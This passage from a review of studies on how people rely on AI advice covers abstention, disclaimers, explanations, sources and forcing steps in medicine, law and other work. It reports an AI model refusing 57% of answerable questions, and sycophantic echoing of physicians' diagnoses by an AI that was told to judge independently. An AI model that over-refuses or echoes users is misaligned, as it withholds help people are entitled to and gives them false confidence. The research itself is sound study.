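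Models often fail to abstain when they should. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice medical questions and let models choose "insufficient information". A Llama model chose it in 15.6% of cases and a Mistral model in 23.8%. But abstention can still be a useful signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong than on those they had got right, in every combination of model, question set and prompt for which it reports abstention rates.

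A model can also refuse to answer too often. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a test in which a Llama model had the lowest rate of invented answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer.

#### How people rate refusals

In an experiment published in September 2026, Nahar and colleagues showed 599 American adults 18 questions with responses that appeared to come from an AI system. The system answered every question for some participants and refused to answer two or four of them for others, with or without a short reason. Half of the answers it gave were wrong.

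People rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, but they were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were more common. A developer who tuned a model to maximise satisfaction ratings would push it towards guessing instead of refusing.

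People did not think the system's answers were more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. They were correct, because the researchers spread the refusals evenly across the questions, and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. The experiment does not show how people would judge a system that refused mainly when it was likely to be wrong. They might need some experience with such a system before they noticed that its answers were more accurate.

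#### How refusals affect later advice

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured how people used an AI's advice after it had declined to give any. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each time, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. For some participants, the AI gave advice every time. For the rest, it gave none on two randomly chosen decisions among the middle four. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help.

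On the last two decisions, everyone received advice. The effect of the earlier silences depended on how people rated their own financial expertise:

| Participants | AI always advised: accepted later advice | AI sometimes abstained: accepted later advice |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, although the small fall among the 340 others could be due to chance. Constant advice seems to have tired the self-rated experts. When the AI always advised, their acceptance of its advice on decisions they had initially got wrong fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. Their acceptance did not fall when the AI sometimes abstained.

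Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the statistical analysis the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, and the rest remains unexplained.

The result could matter for professionals who ignore good advice, such as the Kenyan clinical officers who fully followed only 19.5% of the assistant's red alerts. They might pay more attention to an assistant that interrupted less often. The experiment shows that abstention can reduce underreliance, but its participants were members of the public who considered themselves knowledgeable. The AI's advice was also always right, so the experiment could not test whether the same people would have accepted more wrong advice too.

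*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports mixed reactions to abstention among users of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research that explains why when it cannot answer a question. One user called an "I don't know" response "half of the answer" they were looking for, while another did not want "no answer" as an option. Someone who still needs a figure for a report may ask a different LLM that is more willing to guess.

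### General warnings and disclaimers

A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so, like the constant 80% display, it cannot help a user tell them apart. It can at best persuade people to check more, and it may make them reject more good answers. One comparison tested a disclaimer and other remedies on tasks that included law-school admission questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the remedies reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

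The test most relevant to professionals is an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). Medical students used ChatGPT to work out diagnoses, with or without the standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not significantly change how they took the advice. This does not rule out a small effect, but it gives hospitals little reason to depend on such a notice. Across the studies they reviewed, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

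One reason may be that many people already know that AI output can be wrong, but not which answers are wrong. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, many participants mentioned that AI output could be wrong, including some who saw no uncertainty display. Yet the group without a display accepted about half of the wrong answers.

Disclaimers in medical advice have not clearly done better. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, a rash or a child's fever. They did not recruit participants as medical professionals. The researchers themselves judged ten of the answers accurate and five inaccurate. Some answers had a disclaimer, and some used more tentative language than others.

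The tentative language seems to have made little impression. Averaging the published scores for how confident the chatbot sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7, gives these results:

| Type of advice | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate | 4.0 | 4.1 |

This seems to conflict with the strong effect of wording that Steyvers and colleagues found, but the answers in their study opened with an explicit statement such as "I am not sure". One of the tentative medical answers instead said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Readers could easily take that as reassurance, and 36% agreed that the advice was accurate when it was not.

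It is harder to tell whether the disclaimers made people more cautious, because the share who said they would seek a second opinion varied widely both with and without them. For answers with a disclaimer, it ranged from 50% to 89%. The highest figure was for an answer that called heartburn "never dangerous", which most people had recognised as inaccurate. The other four inaccurate answers had no disclaimer, and the share for those ranged from 41% to 88%.

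Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of each. Participants also all saw the answers in the same order and reported only what they would do. In a clinic, seeking a second opinion takes time and may require an available colleague, so doctors might do it less often than the survey suggests.

More specific warnings have shown some promise. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail improved error checking and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. However, the BCG consultants whose training warned them about GPT-4's weakness at the kind of problem they were given did no better than the others. Still, a warning that an LLM often confuses the rights of the two parties to a contract would at least tell the solicitor what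 to look for in clause 14. The firm would have to find out where its model fails before writing such a warning, and repeat the work when the model changed.

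## Tests of explanations and cited sources

Unlike a warning about particular mistakes, an explanation can help even if nobody knows in advance where the LLM goes wrong, because the user can check the reasons given with each answer. If reasons expose errors to people able to check them, explanations should reduce acceptance of wrong answers. For example, a solicitor who reads that the client may leave the contract because "the Supplier may terminate" will see that the clause gives that right to the other party. But reasons may also persuade people whether or not they are true, because a fluent argument looks like the product of careful thought. In that case, explanations should increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

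### When checking is cheap enough

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends on how much effort it saves, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage may need as long to study the AI's explanation as to read the passage.

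Their argument can be simplified to one condition. Let B be the most effort that a person would spend to avoid a wrong answer. An explanation gets someone to check who otherwise would not if:

effort to check the explanation < B < effort to do the task alone

A person who is willing to spend enough effort to do the task can check the answer without an explanation. If the explanation takes more effort than the person is willing to spend, they will ignore it and either accept the answer or reject it on a hunch.

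Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium-sized ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes.

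Further experiments varied the two sides of the condition. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following them through a large maze is slow. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as expected if a larger reward raises B.

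The maze was a favourable test for explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a fault that anyone could see, such as a path through a wall. An LLM's explanation for a wrong answer may have no obvious fault, or one that only a specialist would notice. Still, the condition suggests which explanations might help the solicitor. Comparing the answer with a quotation from clause 14 takes a minute, while reading the contract takes two hours. An explanation of how the clause fits with the rest of the agreement saves much less effort, because the solicitor would have to read the rest to check it.

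### Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong place

Doctors have more often tested explanations from image-analysis systems than from LLMs. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians vignettes, including chest X-rays, about patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Each then saw predictions from a standard AI model on three vignettes and from a deliberately biased one on another three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

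| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The experiment measured accuracy without AI, so it shows that the biased predictions lowered accuracy. The heatmaps did not significantly reduce that loss. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss.

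The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some of its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how, so a clinician had to work out that the highlighted bones indicated age and that the model was using age as a substitute for disease.

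Other simple explanations have also made little difference to doctors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced them, but showing which features of the patient had most affected a suggestion did not add to that influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanations' usefulness did not match the explanations' effect on their prescriptions. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw image explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant. These results give little support to either prediction, since the explanations neither exposed many errors nor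 did much to persuade doctors to follow the AI.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

An LLM can write out its inference, so a doctor does not have to guess what a highlighted area means. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested three formats on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

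Twenty-four of the radiologists worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, including any mistakes. One group of 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another group of 30 saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. The remaining 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
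|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 13 of 20 (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The figures are ranges because the researchers separated cases by whether GPT-4's explanation was also right. They counted radiologists as following GPT-4's diagnosis if their own matched it, even if they would have reached it unaided.

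Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, beating the bare answer by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge when GPT-4 was right or wrong. That is a plausible explanation for the advantage over the ranked list, but not over the bare answer. The published percentages imply that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 28 of 92 readings with the reasoning (30%) and 34 of 120 with the bare answer (28%), so the reasoning did not make them less likely to repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

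Radiologists followed a correct GPT-4 diagnosis in 340 of all 460 readings (73.9%) when they saw its reasoning, and in 320 of all 480 (66.7%) when they saw only its answer. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole gap in accuracy between the two groups, so correcting GPT-4's errors contributed about equally to both groups' scores.

About 4.4 of the 7.2 points came from GPT-4 getting one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The other 2.8 came from radiologists following its correct diagnoses slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 89%. Accepting more good advice is a benefit, but it reduces underreliance rather than automation bias.

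Spitzer and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the format from GPT-4's accuracy. They compared only the cases in which its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with the bare answer, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Judging by the percentages, only eight cases appear to have remained, and the researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases where AI support mattered more. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning than with the bare answer (P = .016). The format may have had some effect of its own, but the trial doesn't show that it helped radiologists catch errors.

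The ranked list is more concerning because radiologists followed its first diagnosis in most of the seven cases where that diagnosis was wrong. In three of those seven, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete and discourages people from thinking of others. Psychologists have found the same effect with diagrams of possible causes.

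The size of this effect is uncertain, however. The list was wrong on more cases than the other formats, so the percentages for wrong diagnoses come from different sets of cases. Some of the additional cases may have had a tempting wrong answer that radiologists would have chosen even without AI.

### Explanations that feel helpful

Radiologists could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the images and their own knowledge. Most participants in Palod and colleagues' study of false trust could not check the answers to the examination problems. Participants rated their familiarity with each problem before judging the LLM's answer, and these ratings give some indication of who benefits from an explanation.

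When participants said they knew the answer, they judged the LLM's answer correctly 80% of the time without any explanation, and no type of explanation improved this. When they did not know how to solve the problem, they judged correctly 47% of the time without an explanation and 51% to 59% with one. Explanations may therefore have informed people who could not solve the problem themselves. But each format had only 25 participants, and splitting their answers by familiarity makes the estimates less reliable.

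Participants judged the model's answers less accurately when they found its reasoning trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers that came with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful sign of a wrong answer.

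That sign disappears if the explanation is well written whether or not the answer is right. Participants most often found an explanation helpful (83% of the time) when a second model had written it afterwards to argue that the first model's answer was right. GPT-4 similarly defended its recommendation when consultants questioned it. A company that chose the explanations its users liked best could therefore select the most persuasive ones.

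Many commercial LLMs show a summary of their reasoning instead of the full trace. These summaries persuaded participants less than full traces did. With summaries, participants accepted 66% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. But when they had some idea of how to solve a problem and needed more time, they judged only 52% of answers correctly with a summary, compared with 64% with arguments for and against. Busy professionals may often be in that position, though these participants were not professionals.

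### What sources add

A source lets the user check an answer against something the model did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues compared sources with explanations in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional LLM, which was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

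| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, as the persuasion account predicts. Sources made them accept right answers more often and wrong ones less often, as a useful check should.

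Sources alone gave the best results in this experiment, but whether they would do so elsewhere depends on how often the LLM is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7. By the net-effect formula, the explanation would improve overall accuracy if the LLM were right more than about 57% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an LLM that was right 80% of the time, they would get about 69% of questions right with both sources and an explanation, and about 65% with sources alone.

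Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers exposed the mistake by contradicting themselves. In one, the LLM claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. As in the maze experiments, people rejected more wrong answers when the explanation contained a visible fault. However, the researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

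### When people open a citation

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened at least one for only 26% of the answers that had them. When the LLM was wrong, participants who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question and answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

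Adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation also raised people's average confidence in their final answer, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. It reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%, although only 28% opened a source. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible. Others took missing sources as a reason to reject an answer, which would protect them only if the LLM tended to omit sources when it was wrong.

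How often people open sources depends heavily on the setting. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher, and their source-clicking rate was 64%. Being observed, or having to explain themselves, may have made them more careful. A lawyer working alone against a deadline may behave more like the online participants, though a professional duty to check could make the lawyer more careful.

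A satisfying explanation may also discourage people from checking sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened sources for 25% of answers with an explanation and 28% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, however, people opened far fewer links when they saw a diagram of the model's reasoning. If people open sources mainly when an answer leaves them in doubt, they will check well-argued errors least often.

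The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were all real and relevant, and most seemed accurate. But an LLM used at work may cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, as Alimardani found in his students' assignments. Such a citation falsely reassures readers who don't open it, and even those who do may have to read many pages to find that it doesn't support the claim. The maze experiments suggest that a link to the exact sentence would help more than a link to a sixty-page document, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this.

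### Experts and helpful-looking diagrams

Technical experts can also assume an answer is correct because it is clearly displayed. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025), Li, Appleby and colleagues observed 14 data science and AI practitioners who focused on cybersecurity. Eight rated themselves as experts in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. The participants used LinkQ, a system in which an LLM turns a question into a database query. LinkQ showed them each stage of the process, a diagram of the query, and the results with links to the database entries.

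The researchers told participants that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, demonstrated an unexpected result and put caution icons beside LLM-written text. Participants still often believed wrong answers, and some made up reasons for them. When LinkQ wrongly returned no security vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, one participant reasoned that Chrome probably had none because it was so well supported.

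The experts sometimes checked the diagram of the query instead of the answer, and they tended to trust the answer if the query looked the way they expected. One was certain, before running the query, that the answer would be right. The diagram made the query's structure easy to check, but a query can look sensible and still return a wrong or incomplete result. The user has to check the result itself to catch such an error.

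Half of the participants checked answers by opening the linked database entries, and five cross-checked them against related facts. Four accepted answers without checking them, more often with a specialised cybersecurity database than with a general one. Most knew the subject but had never used the specialised database, and felt less able to judge its results.

Li and colleagues think the displays contributed to this overtrust, especially the diagram of LinkQ's progress, which was the participants' favourite feature. They base this on what participants said as they worked. No group used LinkQ without the displays, and the researchers did not report how many wrong answers each person accepted, so the study cannot show how much difference the displays made.

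Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, saw similar behaviour when five graduate students used a chatbot that showed the database entries behind its answers. The researchers had planted errors, such as reversing whether a chemical was associated with more or less of a disease. The students tended to stick with the chatbot's answer and trust the structured evidence too much. The researchers then built a system that let users inspect and correct the evidence, and six people with experience in food science tried it. Some used their own knowledge to recognise gaps in the database. But if the retrieved evidence lacked a fact that users didn't already know, they could not tell from the screen that it was missing. Citations have the same limit, because a link to clause 14 would not lead the solicitor to the renewal clause.

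## Tests of forced verification and of who judges first

Explanations and sources help only people who stop to use them. Cognitive forcing means building a step into the work that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors already use steps of this kind, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before a final diagnosis. For the solicitor who asks an LLM about clause 14, a forcing step could take several forms:

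- Deciding first: the solicitor records whether the client may terminate before the LLM's answer appears.
- A delay: the answer appears only after, say, 30 seconds, which gives the solicitor time to start thinking.
- Advice on request: the answer stays hidden until the solicitor clicks a button.
- A required reason: the solicitor has to write down why the answer is right, or what it assumes, before using it.
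- A required check: the solicitor has to open clause 14 and copy out the words that support the answer.

Solicitors can form their own view before the LLM's answer influences them if they have to decide first, if the answer is delayed, or if it appears only on request. A solicitor who already has an answer can also check the LLM's with less effort, by comparing the two. When solicitors are required to give a reason or carry out a check, they do so after seeing the advice, when they may already believe it.

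### A test with photographs of meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these steps on 199 American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of how much carbohydrate they would save and how similar they would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

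Each participant used two designs. In some, the advice and explanation appeared at once. In others, participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. There was also a version without AI. The results for picking the right ingredient were as follows:

| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
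| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps cut acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points. This removed a little under half of the harm from the wrong advice, but people given a forcing step still did far worse on these meals than people without AI.

Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step. The forcing steps therefore seem to have also made people reject some good advice. A forcing step would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time, given a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right. This threshold is rough, because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages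 and could be due to chance. It also gives all mistakes equal weight.

The three forcing steps (deciding first, waiting for advice and clicking to see it) did not differ significantly in their effects. Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex than those with immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Many professionals would probably switch such a step off if they could.

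Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the half of participants who scored higher, forcing steps reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing steps mostly help people who already like to think hard. They may be right, but a significant result in one half and not in the other does not establish a difference between them. When the AI was wrong, both halves picked the right ingredient much more often with a forcing step (29% compared with 8% in the upper half, and 26% compared with 9% in the lower half). The participants who disliked the steps were those in the upper half.

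*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition.

### Trainee teachers who judged first

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, used a task closer to professional work to test the effect of deciding before seeing AI advice. The 240 participants, trainee teachers at a Chinese university, read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one description, a student rarely volunteered answers but took notes and finished every task. The misleading advice was that this student was not engaged and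 that the teacher should call on students at random.

GPT-4 drafted the advice, and Yan edited it so that half the recommendations matched the answers a panel of seven experts had chosen and half contained a plausible mistake. One group recorded a plan and a reason, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. Another group saw the advice before answering and could then reread the case and revise. A third worked without AI. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason were right.

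| Outcome | Judged first (72 people) | Saw the advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both parts of the misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer after correct advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it before making their own judgment did significantly worse than the group without AI. Trainees who judged first did about as well as that group. This fits the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, in which physicians were less able to resist wrong advice if they saw it before forming their own view.

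Although the trainees judged first, they still changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice. Since 53.5% of their final answers were right, they must have abandoned at least 16% of their initial right answers.

It is less certain that judging first left accuracy unchanged when the advice was correct. The observed loss was only 1 point. If that is accurate, judging first would improve overall accuracy unless the AI were right more than about 94% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval is also compatible with a loss of roughly 12 points, which would lower that threshold to about 57%. Yan did not design the experiment to show that the two orders are equally good when the advice is correct. A firm whose LLM is usually right would need to know the size of this loss before requiring everyone to judge first.

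### The order of opinions in diagnosis

The order seems to matter less when the model is usually right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* reports a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues in which 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. For 27 physicians, the AI gave its opinion first. The other 43 first answered with their usual resources, such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. In both groups, the AI could then compare the two opinions and comment on each diagnosis, and physicians could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

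Physicians scored an average of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 43 physicians who answered before consulting the AI scored 75% on that first answer, which is the trial's figure for usual resources. The AI alone averaged 87%. Answers were marked out of 19 points for plausible diagnoses, supporting evidence and next steps, so these percentages are not the share of diagnoses that were correct.

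The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first, a significant difference. Seeing the AI's answer early may lead physicians to adopt more of it, which would raise their scores when the AI outscores them. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial cannot show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong.

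The trial suggests that having physicians paste the whole case into the model can reduce underreliance. With this procedure, nearly all of them saw a full answer from a strong model. The vignettes and marking scheme were the same as in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with ordinary GPT-4 gained almost nothing. The physicians in this trial also had more experience with generative AI than the earlier group, so the procedure may not explain the whole improvement.

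#### An AI that echoes the clinician

Everett and colleagues found that asking a person to decide first may not produce the two independent opinions it is meant to, because the person's answers can influence the AI. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case on its own before considering the physician's answers. Yet in 48% of the 29 cases in which it went second, its list of five diagnoses contained all three of the physician's. For comparison, they matched 29 lists that the AI had produced without seeing a physician's answers with physicians' diagnoses of the same cases, and only 3% contained all three. The AI also repeated all of the physician's next steps in 52% of cases when it went second, compared with 24% when it went first.

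The researchers ran this analysis only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample came from two of the six vignettes. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and one would expect it from a sycophantic model.

An invented example shows what the echo costs. Suppose a solicitor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and an LLM does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the answer is right with probability:

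(0.70 × 0.80) ÷ (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 90%

Now suppose the LLM sees the solicitor's answer and repeats it half the time. The two agree more often, but an agreed answer is right only 78% of the time. A solicitor who does not know that the LLM sometimes repeats their answer will be too confident when it agrees.

The order of work therefore affects how independent the two opinions are. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may adopt it, and an AI that is shown the physician's answer first may repeat it. Software could avoid both problems by giving the model only the case, storing its answer and revealing it after the physician has decided. A solicitor can achieve part of this by asking the model who may terminate under clause 14 without adding "I think the client can".

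### Questions about an AI's plan

Requiring people to give a reason is harder to test, because they can write one without thinking. The closest test with an LLM is an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) on prompts that made people examine how an AI had approached a writing task. Over about an hour, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed AI output for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

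Participants first judged whether the output was ready to use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback, which showed whether they had noticed the error.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the flawed work least often, and people who considered what might go wrong accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the one without a prompt. Doing both exercises brought no significant improvement either, although participants rated the combination more helpful than either exercise alone.

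A further analysis, which adjusted for differences among people and tasks, reversed the order of all four groups. People who looked for assumptions now had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly compared with people who had no prompt. People also did better on the tasks with errors, whereas in the raw results they did worse. Swapping the codes for right and wrong judgements would produce this pattern, and in that case looking for assumptions did help. But because the two analyses disagree, the experiment is not firm evidence that either prompt is better than none.

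Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such prompts might work. Several had read the draft and paid little attention to the plan or the original material. Answering the questions required them to look at the plan, and they often went back to the original material as well. If going back to the original material is what helps, requiring people to open it would be simpler. None of the experiments described here tested that requirement on its own, although it is the most obvious step for a lawyer checking a citation.

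### Advice that leaves the user to find the answer

Another way to make people think is to give them an argument without its conclusion. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other remedies in an experiment with 400 American crowdworkers. Each person answered two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

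Some people saw plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, or with an "implicit answer", which argued for one option without naming it. The figures below cover LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
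| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made participants significantly less likely to accept wrong advice. They also seem to have made participants less likely to accept right advice, though these declines were smaller and could be due to chance. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Neither method did significantly better than plain advice on this measure.

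The reminder raised the ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (P = .04), which is an exception to the summary by Palod and colleagues that the remedies did not improve appropriate reliance. The exception is weak, because Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this ratio across the two kinds of task and only this one was significant. The reminder did not improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect that people would learn to ignore a fixed reminder that they saw every day.

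None of the remedies made people's final LSAT answers significantly more accurate. One reason is that only 36% of their first answers were right, so people who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own. Across all the groups, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one.

Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, yet the people who saw plain advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. Yan's trainees resisted misleading advice better, perhaps because they knew enough about teaching to trust their first answers. Deciding first gives people something to compare with the advice, but this helps little if their own answer was close to a guess. A solicitor is therefore likely to benefit more from deciding first on a familiar kind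 of contract than on an unfamiliar one.

The jar experiment shows that a forcing step can make people give up on good advice. The implicit version of the advice left out the last calculation, so people had to do it themselves. They moved towards bad advice in 57% of cases, compared with 85% for people who saw the advice in full, but they also moved towards good advice less often (67% compared with 91%). Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the people who saw it in full. Some of them probably decided the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

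### The cost of checking and correcting

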